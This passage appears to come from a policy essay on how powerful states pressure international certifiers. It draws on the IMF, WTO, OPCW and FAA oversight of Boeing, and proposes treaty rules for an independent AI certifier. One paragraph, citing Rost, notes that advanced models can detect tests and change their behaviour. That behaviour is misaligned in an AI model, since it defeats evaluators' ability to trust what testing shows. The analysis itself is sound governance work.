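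The investigators did not describe any Chinese threat to withhold money. Complaints were enough, because the Bank's leaders knew what they needed from China and could work out what would please it. This kind of pressure is harder to detect than Bolton's visit to The Hague. In this case, it came to light only because employees reported irregularities internally in 2020, more than two years after the altered ranking of China appeared. Scoring also required judgment, for example about how to treat a new law that officials had only begun to apply, so the team could make each change look like an ordinary correction.

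### How often do powerful states get their way?

Three famous cases can't show how common such interference is. Political scientists have more systematic evidence from the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble. Its work resembles certification because it sets conditions for a loan and then judges whether the borrower has met them.

Randall Stone studied that second step in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. The IMF is supposed to suspend a loan when the borrower breaks its conditions. Stone found that it enforced this rule less strictly for countries with close ties to powerful states, which he measured by American aid, similar voting at the United Nations and membership of organisations such as the Commonwealth. The conditions were often strict but, as with the special conditions for the Boeing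 787's battery, they achieved little when the judgement of compliance was weak.

Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) offers a general explanation. An international organisation has formal rules that give smaller states a fair share of influence, and leading states respect those rules in ordinary times because the other states would otherwise leave. But everyone understands that a leading state may override the rules informally when its most important interests are at stake. If he is right, an AI certifier could build an excellent record by refusing dozens of minor systems without showing that it could refuse the one a leading state cared about most.

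In *Global horse trading* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for the same influence among temporary members of the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's fifteen seats rotate among countries that serve for two years. A country that gains one of these seats suddenly matters more to the United States and the IMF's other large shareholders, while its economy stays much the same. Using data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, they found that a country was more likely to take part in an IMF programme while it held a seat.

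*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) covers the terms of up to 314 IMF loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Countries on the Security Council received about 30% fewer conditions, for example about 14 where they would otherwise have faced 20.

Because seats rotate, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of America's friends with everyone else, but seats aren't assigned at random. Countries campaign for them, and those that win may differ from the rest in ways the statistics miss. The timing of aid makes it less likely that such differences explain the result. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the Council and fell back when it left. The increase was larger in years when the Council had important decisions to make.

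Some organisations resist this pressure better than others. Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compares the performance of about fifty international organisations, using donor governments' evaluations. He found that organisations performed better when they had real freedom to set their own policies, and that their founding documents were a poor guide to whether they had it. That freedom depended more on stable alliances with groups besides governments, such as charities and businesses, that would defend the organisation, and on doing work that states found difficult to monitor, such as running projects in remote places.

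His measure has a weakness, because the governments that rated these organisations may have preferred the ones that served them well. An organisation that performs well may also attract allies more easily. But his explanation fits the earlier cases reasonably well. Bustani had a fixed term and the support of a treaty, but neither kept him in office when few governments would defend him openly.

An AI certifier would struggle to meet Lall's second condition. A government can hardly follow every decision in a large food-aid programme, but it can easily see whether a certifier has passed a new system from the country's leading AI company. The certifier would therefore depend mainly on allies. Scientists, insurers and the governments of countries without leading AI companies would have some reason to support an honest refusal, but none of them could match the influence of the United States or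 China.

### Pressure on AI evaluators and regulators

No government has yet given a certifier the power to refuse a leading state's most important AI system, so no certifier has had to do it. The available evidence concerns weaker bodies and lower stakes. Most of it comes from the United States, where official instructions often become public. The lack of similar reports from China doesn't show that Chinese evaluators are freer.

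In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test AI systems for risks such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, but the department also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An evaluator with that job has a conflict of interest if a foreign regulator asks whether an American system is safe.

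Some of the pressure was less public. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the institute's outside research partners had received new instructions that dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". An elected government is entitled to set priorities for an agency it funds, and the *Wired* article doesn't suggest that anyone had to change a test result. But new priorities can change which tests an evaluator runs, so a government can prevent unwelcome findings without having to suppress any.

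American officials have also pressured foreign regulators. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. In April, *Bloomberg* reported that the US mission to the European Union had written to the European Commission to oppose its code of practice for developers of advanced AI. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. A threat to withhold chips would be especially serious for a country that wanted its own computing power to test foreign AI.

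The Commission published its code anyway in July 2025, and several leading American developers signed it. But in November it proposed delaying the parts of its AI law that cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Outsiders can't tell how much the American threats contributed. Many European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that businesses needed to comply were late. As with Canada and the Gulfstream jets, the proposal suited a powerful government but could also be justified on other grounds.

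A dispute over an AI certificate would probably be harder to settle than the one over the jets. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six cases of AI oversight, from sentencing software to companies' voluntary commitments. When a simple tool is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, a regulator can fix this by making the maker disclose how it works. Rost argues that disclosure helps much less with the most advanced systems, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and full access to a model doesn't solve this. The comparison rests on one person's ratings, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The comparison also can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions, because the most advanced systems in the sample have some of the weakest oversight.

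If Rost is right, a powerful government could easily contest a certifier's refusal. Gulfstream can settle the argument about icing by testing its fuel system in the cold and showing the results to both regulators. But a developer whose system failed an alignment review could produce hundreds of tests that the system had passed, and its government could call the refusal protectionist. Even if the certifier were correct, it might have no test result that would convince a neutral country.

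## Do reforms last once the disaster fades?

A certifier can refuse approval more easily when a recent disaster has made approval look risky. EASA could withhold approval of the 737 MAX in 2020 partly because people remembered its two recent crashes. An AI treaty would have to work for decades, including long periods without a disaster. US aircraft certification since 2020 gives some idea of how reforms fare over time. Congress tightened the rules after the crashes, and Boeing has since regained some of the authority it lost.

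### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains the act's provisions to members of Congress. Many of these provisions respond to something that went wrong on the MAX.

| On the MAX | Under the 2020 Act |
|---|---|
| Boeing played down MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose how critical automated systems work and fail, or pay up to $1 million per violation |
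| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds | Manufacturers must use realistic response times and give the FAA the data behind their safety assessments |
| Boeing promised Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulator training | Manufacturers can't offer rebates tied to training before the FAA has set the requirements |
| Boeing chose its own authorized representatives | The FAA must approve each one |
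| Representatives had little direct contact with FAA engineers | Neither Boeing nor the FAA may forbid contact between representatives and the FAA's assigned advisers |
| Boeing delivered aircraft with a cockpit alert that didn't work as approved | A manufacturer can be fined up to $1 million for each aircraft it presents that doesn't match the approved design |

The disclosure rule addresses the main reason the FAA misunderstood MCAS, which was that Boeing had described the software as an addition to an existing system. A company could try that again, but it would now have to disclose any poor handling that the software has to correct, which is almost exactly what MCAS was meant to do.

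The Act kept the ODA programme. Boeing's employees can still make safety findings, although the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour in a system safety assessment before delegating it. The Act also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the FAA to make full use of delegation and to measure its progress in speeding up certification. Congress had passed that law less than a month before the Lion Air crash.

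The ban on interfering with representatives is narrow. Under the U.S. Code, a supervisor at an aircraft manufacturer can face a civil penalty for "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, meant to influence a representative's work. The ban also covers giving representatives other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. A manager who quietly passes over a difficult engineer for promotion would be hard to punish under either provision. Representatives must report interference to an office within their own company, which investigates and then informs the FAA.

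Congress has kept watching, though less closely. Until September 2023, the Act required the FAA to brief two committees every 90 days on its approval of representatives. In 2024 Congress extended the briefings to 2028 but cut them to two a year.

### The cockpit-alert deadline

From 27 December 2022, the Act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner design without a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first. The FAA had excused the original MAX from a similar rule. When the deadline arrived, Boeing was still working on the smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, neither of which had such a system. The company argued that pilots who fly several versions of the 737 are safer if the alerts are the same in all of them. Relatives of people killed in the crashes campaigned against an exemption.

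In late December 2022, Congress exempted any aircraft whose maker had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, it required two improvements to every MAX, including those already in service. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes them as a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which gives the aircraft another check on its sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Europe had obtained Boeing's agreement to better sensor data, and Canada had insisted that pilots be able to switch off the stick shaker, so Congress was putting into American law much of what foreign regulators wanted.

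This was a reasonable exchange, because a strict deadline would have covered only new designs, while the amendment also covers hundreds of aircraft already carrying passengers. But Congress tied the improvements to the certification of the MAX 10 instead of to fixed dates, so each delay to that aircraft also delayed improvements to the others. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). As a result, new MAX aircraft must have the improvements from October 2027, and the rest of the fleet by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

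### What an outside panel found at Boeing

The Act also ordered an independent review of Boeing's ODA. A panel drawn from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and manufacturers started work in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its members held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

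By then Boeing had more than 1,000 people in its ODA unit. It had separated the unit's management from the design teams in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson to advise representatives in 2022. The panel thought the new structure was better but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay also helped assess that engineer's work for the FAA each year. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders treated them differently or gave them assignments they hadn't asked for.

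The panel asked Boeing for data showing whether its reforms had worked, and Boeing supplied none. This is a serious gap because Boeing could have collected such data by repeating its 2016 survey of representatives to see whether fewer of them felt undue pressure.

FAA staff told the panel that their managers had sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either. The panel didn't date these cases, and its review went back to 2009, so some may have happened before the reforms.

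Boeing's employees doubted that its new safety programme would last. The panel quoted the psychologist James Reason, who wrote in 1997 that a bad accident can convert an organisation to the "safety faith" but that such conversions are often short-lived. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

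### The door panel

On 5 January 2024, about seven weeks before the panel published its report, a two-month-old MAX 9 lost a door plug in flight. A door plug is a section of fuselage that fills an exit the airline doesn't use. The plane, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, had taken off from Portland, Oregon, six minutes earlier and was at nearly 15,000 feet. The crew landed safely, and a flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries.

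The door plug was missing the four bolts that should have held it in place. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces their absence to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there opened the plug in September 2023 to repair some rivets, without making the required record. Others closed it the next day, when none of the technicians trained for the job was at work. Because there was no record, nobody inspected the closure. The plug then crept upwards on each flight until it came off.

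The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. They also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems in how its workers removed and replaced parts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports that both organisations had improved since the accident, but that the board wanted them to get better at identifying manufacturing risks.

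The FAA had taken over issuing all airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so it must have cleared this aircraft itself, which makes the accident hard to blame on delegation. An inspector looking at the finished aircraft had little chance of noticing the missing bolts, and there was no record to suggest that anyone had opened the plug. An inspector in the factory in September might have prevented the accident.

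The FAA did have inspectors in the factories. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) counted more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when FAA policy required only 54. But inspectors mostly chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening that day. They rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays, and they kept no full list of which of the more than 6,800 assembly processes for the 737 and 787 they had already checked. The FAA also hadn't required Boeing to provide enough detail about allegations of undue pressure on its staff. When FAA managers began a request to give Boeing's ODA more functions, they didn't know that investigations into such allegations were still under way.

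### Boeing regains its signature

In September 2025 the FAA began to return to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. A separate type certificate approves the design itself. The fault in MCAS was in the design, so every new MAX in 2018 would have passed even a flawless inspection.

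Boeing had lost this power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after problems with production quality. Both decisions came before the door-plug accident, although some news reports, including Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), link the loss to it. According to FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency would alternate weeks issuing certificates for some aircraft from 29 September. That May, the FAA had renewed Boeing's ODA for three years.

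On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from the following Monday. Over eight months, the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). It also wanted its inspectors to spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. The door-plug accident supports that reasoning, since a final inspection is a poor way to find a fault that workers have already covered during assembly.

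Having Boeing and the FAA certify aircraft in alternating weeks was a better test than most regulators attempt. Both were certifying the same models from the same factories in the same months, so differences in their findings would have been hard to attribute to anything except who did the inspecting. It was still a weak test of whether Boeing would refuse to certify a defective aircraft. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing results, so it had a strong reason to be strict. The two also inspected different aircraft. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second inspector repeated the same reading without warning.

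Eight months is also too short to show whether one side misses rare defects more often than the other. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, and that FAA inspectors missed a dangerous defect in one aircraft per thousand while Boeing's representatives missed twice as many. There would be about a 55% chance that neither side missed any during the test, in which case their results would look identical.

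The FAA's announcement gave no figures and didn't explain how similar the findings had to be. In October 2024 the inspector general had criticised the agency for having no criteria for returning authority to Boeing. The FAA may have set criteria since, but outsiders can't judge the findings without knowing what would have counted as failure.

### Who approves Boeing's designs now?

The July decision didn't change who approves designs. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The agency said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and other critical areas (FAA, 2026). It required changes to the flight-control software and a new engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet.

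According to Ryan, the MAX 10 was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights for it. Shortly before approval, the FAA decided that a software fault affecting some aborted landings was not a safety concern. That may have been correct, but it was the kind of judgement that investigators would examine closely after a crash.

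The FAA evidently did more of the critical design work itself than it had on the original MAX. How much more is unclear, because "directly reviewed" could mean anything from repeating an analysis to reading Boeing's version of it. The FAA has not announced a figure to compare with the 87% of certification tasks it had delegated by November 2016. Boeing's representatives can still approve parts of a design. The next real test of the reforms will be an aircraft that Boeing begins after the crashes have faded from memory.

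### Earned trust or the old cycle?

One way to interpret the return of Boeing's authority is that the FAA withdrew it for good reason, waited almost six years in the case of the MAX, ran a comparison, and restored it when the results were good. A regulator that never returned authority would give a company little reason to improve and would tie up inspectors who could be more useful elsewhere.

The FAA may instead be repeating an old cycle. It identified the risks of delegation with the 787's battery in 2013, yet later delegated most of the MAX's certification. Congress encouraged delegation in 2018, reversed itself in 2020 and then eased the alert deadline in 2022. Semafor reports that Boeing's chief executive has helped to mend relations with regulators, and that the FAA has lifted some limits on production. Both could reflect real improvement, or a regulator growing too comfortable with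 the company again.

Better data could separate these explanations.

| Evidence | If Boeing has earned trust | If the cycle is resuming | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found after delivery | No more common in aircraft that Boeing certified | More common, or more serious | Serious defects are rare, and older aircraft have had longer to reveal them |
| Share of design tasks delegated | Stable, with the FAA keeping the critical ones | Rises during each project, as on the MAX | One critical task can matter more than fifty routine ones |
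| Representatives' reports of pressure | Few in an anonymous survey | Many in the survey, but few formal complaints | A fall in formal complaints can mean less pressure or more fear |
| Certificates that representatives refuse | Some refusals, which managers accept | Almost none | Good production would also reduce refusals |

The anonymous survey would probably be the most informative, because pressure on representatives should show up before any defect does. Boeing had its survey results in November 2016, almost two years before the first MAX crash. The FAA could also continue its comparison by occasionally taking back a week of certification work without warning.

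On present evidence, the FAA's decision to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again looks more like correction than erosion. The FAA made the change openly, after a test, and can reverse it. The FAA was also doing this check itself before the door-plug accident, and the check did not prevent it. A gradual return to delegating critical design work would be more worrying and much harder for outsiders to notice.

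### AI rules loosened without a disaster

Governments have loosened some AI rules before any disaster on the scale of the MAX crashes had shown whether those rules were needed. The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices in August 2027.

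On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both sets of rules. They would apply once supporting technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for products. The Commission's main reason was that the standards were late, which left companies unsure how to comply. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed the later dates, but wanted the rules to start on those dates whether or not the standards were finished.

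There is a good case for calling the delay a correction. Inspectors can't judge compliance consistently without a detailed standard, and when nobody knows how to meet a rule, they are more likely to make the loose judgements that make capture easy. The delay also left in place the AI Act's separate duties for developers of the most advanced models, which had applied since August 2025. But people from industry sit on the committees that write the standards, so companies that benefit from a delay have some influence over whether one is necessary. And because the high-risk rules had never applied, nobody had evidence that they were too strict.

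One postponement isn't enough to tell whether the rules are eroding. Alaska Airlines' greasing interval also looked reasonable after its first extension. If the rules start in December 2027 with their content intact, the delay will have been a correction. A second postponement, or exemptions that grow while companies wait, would point to erosion. When Congress eased the cockpit-alert rule, it at least obtained improvements to the whole MAX fleet. Legislators who delay AI rules could ask for something similar, such as earlier incident reporting.

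The change to the US AI Safety Institute was more abrupt. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. In June the Department of Commerce changed the institute's name and mandate. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that standards would no longer hold back innovators.

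That reason doesn't fit the institute's record very well, because its tests and guidelines were voluntary and it had no power to stop a release. Even so, a new government changed the agency's purpose openly and within a few months, so "erosion" is the wrong word. The institute also kept its work on cyber attacks and biological weapons, so the new mandate may have corrected what the government saw as the wrong priorities without ending the tests that matter most for a treaty. The episode shows treaty drafters the risk of relying on a national institute whose purpose can change after one election.

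In July 2026, according to a headline in Claims Journal, the United States was considering a watchdog for the most advanced AI models, similar to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the firms it regulates, so an AI watchdog funded the same way would depend for money on the companies whose systems it vetted.

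## Treaty rules that would make a certifier harder to pressure

Suppose an AI treaty has been in force for some years, and a leading state wants the certifier to approve its main developer's new system. The certifier's technical staff have tested the system and won't call it safe. The state pays a large share of the certifier's budget, has allies on its 15-member council and fears falling behind a rival. How much those advantages help it depends on rules that the drafters wrote long before. (The figures for this imagined certifier are illustrative.)

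### Replacing the head

The state can apply pressure most quickly by replacing the certifier's head with someone who will overrule the staff. José Bustani's dismissal from the chemical weapons organisation showed that a fixed term is little protection if member states can vote to end it. A treaty could instead let only an independent tribunal remove the head, and only for misconduct or incapacity. The head would stay in office until the tribunal ruled, so an accusation alone would not be enough to remove them. This would also make an incompetent head hard to remove.

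Reappointment gives states another way to pressure the head of a certifier. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the director-general serves four years and can serve a second term if the Executive Council agrees. A director-general who wanted to stay would therefore have to please both the United States and China. A single term of perhaps seven years would remove that incentive.

States can also disable a body by leaving its posts empty. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes through panels, and a losing state could appeal a panel's ruling to an Appellate Body of seven judges. The judges served four-year terms, renewable once, and had no ties to any government, and the WTO paid their expenses from its own budget. But each appointment required a consensus of the members. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge whose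 rulings it had criticised, and it later blocked all new appointments. The European Union's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) dates the end of guaranteed access to binding appeals to 11 December 2019. Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 the United States refused for the 98th time a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies.

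An AI treaty would need a rule for when the council can't agree on who should head the certifier. If the council hadn't chosen a new head two months before the old one's term ended, the certifier could draw a name by lot from a shortlist the members had already approved. A state would then gain nothing by blocking an appointment, although it would try harder to influence the shortlist.

### Cutting the budget

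If a state pays a quarter of a certifier's budget every January, it can threaten the jobs of a quarter of the staff within a year. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until members agreed to cut spending on the Appellate Body.

A five-year budget paid at the start would protect a certifier that refused to certify in the second year, but not in the fifth, when the next payment was due. It would be better for states to pay each year for the budget three years ahead, so that a threat to stop paying would always take three years to affect the certifier's funding. The nearest precedent is probably the fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which donors refill every three years.

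Governments would have to provide several years of funding at the outset, but many legislatures approve spending only one year at a time. A certifier with guaranteed funding might also waste it. The state could still gain influence by offering extra money for projects it liked until the certifier came to depend on that money, so the treaty should also limit voluntary contributions.

### Choosing friendlier testers

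Instead of pressuring the certifier's head, the state might ask for a different team to repeat the tests. This would help the state less if teams were assigned by lot. Random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. At the WTO, three judges heard each case, serving in rotation so that a government couldn't choose its own.

Suppose only five teams can test such a system, and two of them would pass anything from this state. If the certifier draws one team at random, the state has a 40% chance of getting one of those two. If it draws three and lets any of them refuse certification, at least one will be independent. The state would then try to get independent teams off the list, or object to each one drawn. The treaty could limit it to one objection, with written reasons. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move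 between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. With so few specialists, long cooling-off periods would keep good people out of the work.

Experts from a rival state would be useful if the certifier's own staff gave in to pressure, because they would be eager to find whatever the staff had left out. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision in its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory and ask to send an observer. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

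A back-check would require the rival's experts to run their own tests, whereas an observer only watches. To limit spying, they could work at the developer's site under a rule like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, which forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. The host state would probably cite secrecy to restrict what they saw, so the treaty could count a refusal of access as a failed test. The rival might also invent faults, so its finding should send the system to another team chosen by lot rather than block it outright.

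Back-checks should also be automatic. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a request amounts to an accusation. If the certifier picked a random share of systems for back-checks, no state would have to accuse another to start one.

### Handing the test to the developer

The state could also propose that the certifier rely on the developer's own tests. A ceiling on the share of tasks delegated would limit this, but no established body seems to have one. Under a 50% ceiling, the FAA could have delegated at most 45 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification tasks, instead of the 79 it did delegate. Those 45 could still have included the plans that covered MCAS.

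A certifier could get around a percentage limit on delegation by redefining its tasks. Suppose the limit is 50% and it has already delegated 40 of its 80 tasks. If it splits ten of the tasks it kept into two each, it has 90 tasks and can delegate five more, including the most important ones. A list of tasks that the certifier must always do itself would be harder to evade. The list could include tests for hidden objectives, and the treaty could also forbid any new delegation while a system was under review. The certifier would then have to employ people who could do this work, and they are scarce and expensive.

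### Publishing the finding before the vote

WTO members can't vote on a panel's report until 20 days after they receive it, and those who object must give written reasons at least 10 days before the meeting. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors' final report goes to every member state as well as to the Executive Council that reviews it. If the imagined certifier published its staff's refusal to certify in the same way, the state's allies would have to explain why they were voting against a finding that everyone could read.

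The state would then have more reason to interfere before publication, as happened with the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings. WTO panels show the disputing governments an interim report and invite comments, but the final report must discuss the arguments made in those comments. An AI certifier could also deposit a sealed copy of its staff's first finding before the state saw any draft, and would have to explain every later change to that finding. WTO rules also forbid private contact with a panel about its case. A similar rule for the AI certifier wouldn't stop officials from telephoning its staff, but a recorded call would be evidence of a breach rather than ordinary diplomacy.

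Publishing the full report might help people misuse the system. The public version could leave out the test details but give the finding and the main reasons for it, while council members could read the full report under secrecy rules.

### Protecting the staff

An engineer who refuses to certify a system may be a citizen of the state that wants it certified. The WTO keeps the opinions of individual panellists and judges anonymous, and a certifier could similarly publish its finding without naming the people who made it. If the team is small, though, the state might still guess who refused.

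Staff also need somewhere to report pressure. Boeing's representatives must report interference to an office inside their own company, which is a poor model. Scher and colleagues' draft would require the technical body to maintain protected channels for whistleblowers. In the imagined case, the treaty could also suspend any approval that draws a credible complaint until outside investigators have examined the complaint. The suspension would take effect before the launch, whereas Bustani won his case too late to affect the decisions he had been making. Since someone could use a false complaint to delay a safe system, the investigators would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days.

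No treaty can fully protect an engineer whose government threatens their relatives or future career at home. The certifier could offer its staff permanent posts and help them settle abroad, but some would still give in to the pressure.

### Voting in a council of fifteen

The state now takes the matter to the council, where it controls six votes: its own and those of five allies.

| Voting rule | Votes needed to approve the refused system | Extra votes the state must win | Effect on a system that is really safe |
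|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority approves | 8 | 2 | Eight opponents can block it |
| Two-thirds majority approves | 10 | 4 | Six opponents can block it |
| Everyone must approve | 15 | 9 | Any one rival can block it |
| Staff's decision stands unless three-quarters overturn it | 12 | 6 | It needs no vote if the staff pass it, but four members can uphold a mistaken refusal |

The state might win two extra votes with no more than some aid or a trade concession. Four would be harder to get. Requiring unanimity would protect the refusal best, but it would let a rival block every system the state's developers produced, including the safe ones.

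The option in the last row avoids most of this problem because the council votes only if somebody challenges the staff. The OPCW's *Executive Council* describes a similar rule for the chemical weapons organisation's council, which usually decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority but needs three-quarters to stop a challenge inspection. The WTO goes further by adopting a panel's report unless every member agrees to reject it, which the winning side is unlikely to do.

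Much depends on whether the council must vote to confirm the staff's refusal or to overturn it. The state has six of the 15 votes, so it can block anything that requires ten. If the refusal took effect only after two-thirds of the council confirmed it, the state could stop it without winning over any other member. If the refusal stands unless the council overturns it, the state has only half the votes it needs.

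Drafters should also define the required majority as a share of all members, not just of those who vote. Abstentions helped to remove Bustani. If this council required only a majority of votes cast, the leading state's group of six would win if four other members abstained, because only 11 members would be voting. The chemical weapons treaty requires three-quarters of all its council's members, and neither the state that requested the inspection nor the one facing it may vote. Under that rule, the leading state would lose its own vote and would need seven of the nine members outside its group.

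A strong rule against overturning the staff's decisions will also protect their mistakes. A safe system they wrongly refused would stay blocked even if 11 of the 15 members wanted it, so the developer should be able to request a new test by another team after a few months. A dangerous system they wrongly passed could go ahead without a vote. To guard against this, the treaty could let any five members send a pass back for retesting. The leading state could use its six votes to send back every rival system, so each system should be sent back at most once.

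A leading state might not sign such a treaty unless it could block new rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how states might vote on rules built into AI chips, predicts that major states will demand enough votes to do so. Otherwise, other states could vote together against them, for example to force a leading state to share its technology. The IMF meets a similar demand by requiring 50%, 70% or 85% of its board's votes, depending on the decision, according to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025). The United States has about 16% of the votes, enough to block anything that needs 85%. An AI treaty could similarly let a leading state block changes to the rules but not a refusal to certify under the existing ones. Scher and colleagues' Executive Council veto does not distinguish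 between the two.

The state might also try to stop the vote from taking effect. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States appealed a panel's ruling against some of its tax credits to the WTO's Appellate Body, which it had kept empty. The WTO can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body had no members to hear this one. An AI treaty should therefore keep a refusal in force during any appeal and end the appeal automatically if it isn't decided by a set deadline.

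### The value of several certifiers

A treaty could also require several certifiers to agree. Suppose there are three, each working independently and each passing 20% of the unsafe systems it reviews. Because all three must agree, an unsafe system gets through only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

But the leading state can pressure all three at once. If that pressure sways all three 10% of the time, and they work independently otherwise, the figure becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%.

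Requiring every certifier to approve a system also leads to more mistaken refusals. If three certifiers each wrongly refuse a safe system 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will pass it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and at least one will refuse it the other 27%. The table uses the same illustrative error rates to compare this rule with a single certifier and with a majority vote among three.

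| Arrangement | Unsafe system passes, no common pressure | Unsafe system passes, common pressure works 10% of the time | Safe system refused, no common pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| Three, and all must pass it | 0.8% | 10.7% | 27% |
| Three, and a majority must pass it | 10.4% | 19.4% | 2.8% |

A majority vote would suit a product whose failures are limited and repairable. If a wrong approval might cause irreversible harm, it could be worth refusing a quarter of safe systems the first time, especially if the developer can apply again.

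Adding certifiers soon stops helping, because they all face the same pressure. With five, an unsafe system would still pass about 10% of the time. If the treaty's other rules halved that pressure, an unsafe system would pass about 5.8% of the time with three certifiers, a lower rate than any number of certifiers could achieve without those rules.

Certifiers can also fail together without any pressure. Europe and Canada both accepted the 737 MAX because they relied on the same incomplete account of MCAS. Three AI certifiers that used the same tests, or the same data from the developer, would be less independent than they looked.

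### Certificates that expire

Even if the state gets its system certified, a 12-month certificate will expire unless the council renews it. The state will then have to win again the next year, perhaps against a new head and a different team of testers.

Safety certificates for ships already expire under the International Maritime Organization's main safety convention, after at most 12 months for passenger ships and five years for cargo ships. By contrast, the 737's 1967 type certificate has no expiry date, so Boeing could keep amending it.

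A certificate should also lapse after a material change, as Brundage and colleagues propose, but the treaty would need a way to settle which changes are material. Rost praises the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical devices that use AI, in which the maker and the regulator agree beforehand which changes are acceptable and which require a new review. In the imagined case, such an agreement would stop the state from arguing later that a major upgrade was minor.

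Hospitals and businesses might depend on a system by the time its certificate expired, and the state would ask for an extension while the review continued. The treaty could start each review six months before expiry and require the same 12 votes to grant an extension as to overturn a refusal. Expiry would have little effect on a system whose weights the developer had already published.

Drafters should avoid giving the certifier's whole mandate an expiry date. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes that rules enforced through AI chips should lapse unless states periodically renew them, to protect against surveillance and political abuse. That makes sense for a power to shut down computers, but if the certifier's whole mandate needed renewal every five years, the leading state could end it by withholding consent.

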